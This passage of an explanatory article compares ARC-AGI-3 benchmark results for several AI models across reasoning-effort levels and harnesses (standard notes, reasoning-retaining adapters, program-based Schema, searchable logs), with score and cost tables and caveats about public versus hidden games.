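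Chollet accepted general settings of this kind as fair but ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark, in a response quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The article also compares OpenAI's 38.3 per cent with 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5. The comparison does not show which model was better, because the Claude figure appears to come from the hidden games, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored lower than on the public ones.

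### GPT-6 Astra at four levels of effort

ARC Prize later ran its own comparison of harnesses on the hidden games. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. A second harness, the provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and the total cost of each run.

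| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard harness, more reasoning raised the score by 24 points. It also lowered the cost, because the model finished the games in fewer actions. With the adapter, the model already scored 98.4 per cent at medium effort, which left almost no room for improvement.

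At medium effort with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 36 points more than at maximum effort without it, and the run cost less. In the standard harness, the model likely spent much of its additional reasoning reconstructing earlier conclusions that it could keep with the adapter. However, the adapter changes the same two things as OpenAI's settings did, so these runs do not separate their effects either.

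The standard harness lets the model write notes, so it does not test the model without memory. The difference suggests that GPT-6 Astra's notes left out things it needed later. This may be because OpenAI trains its models with their past reasoning in view, which gives them little practice at summarising it. Other models show similar gaps. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 per cent with the standard harness and 97.5 per cent with an adapter, and that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard harness and 100 per cent with an adapter.

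Harnesses cannot explain all the progress. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the hidden games in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. Neither harness retained the model's reasoning, so unless ARC Prize greatly improved its standard harness in between, most of the increase came from the model. ARC Prize noticed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state. This is explicit rule inference, and it worked well. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

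### Storing a rule as a program

A model can also store what it learns somewhere other than its chain of thought. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has the model write the rules of each game as a program. The model decides which parts of the grid are objects, then writes code that predicts how each action changes them. The harness checks these predictions against the record of past moves, and the model revises the program if any are wrong. Once the predictions hold, the model can try out plans in the program before using real actions.

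Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games show how much the harness can matter when the model stays the same.

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

The rise from 38 to 95 per cent suggests that memory was only part of the problem, and that stating a rule exactly and testing it against every observation helps. Schema had a scoring advantage, though. The model first played each game at a lower effort setting, and if it scored below 80, it played again at maximum effort and kept the better score. Keeping the better of two scores raises the average even if the second runs are no better on average than the first.

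A third approach stores everything the model has seen instead of its reasoning. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reached 99.95 per cent with a log kept outside the prompt, which the model searched with code. The research behind this design found that it scored about as well as Schema and another specialised harness while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens. Alexis Fox and her co-authors won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition for a similar approach. A complete log lets a model check a new hypothesis against all earlier moves, including those that did not seem important at the time. Retaining a model's reasoning is therefore not the only way to stop it from losing what it has learned.

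More elaborate software does not always help. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent. It had won an earlier prize that year with an agent called The Duck, which used Qwen3.6-27B, wrote code as it played, and deleted its oldest messages. The team told ARC Prize that its handmade tools lowered the score, and that its gains came from better models and from letting the model see images.

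Most of the near-perfect scores for special harnesses come from the public games, which developers can study while they build. For example, NVIDIA (2026) reports that its coding agent raised Claude Opus 5 from 30 per cent to 100 per cent on the public set, but the 30 per cent seems to be the model's score on the hidden games. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent is stronger evidence, because ARC Prize measured it on hidden games with settings not designed for those games.
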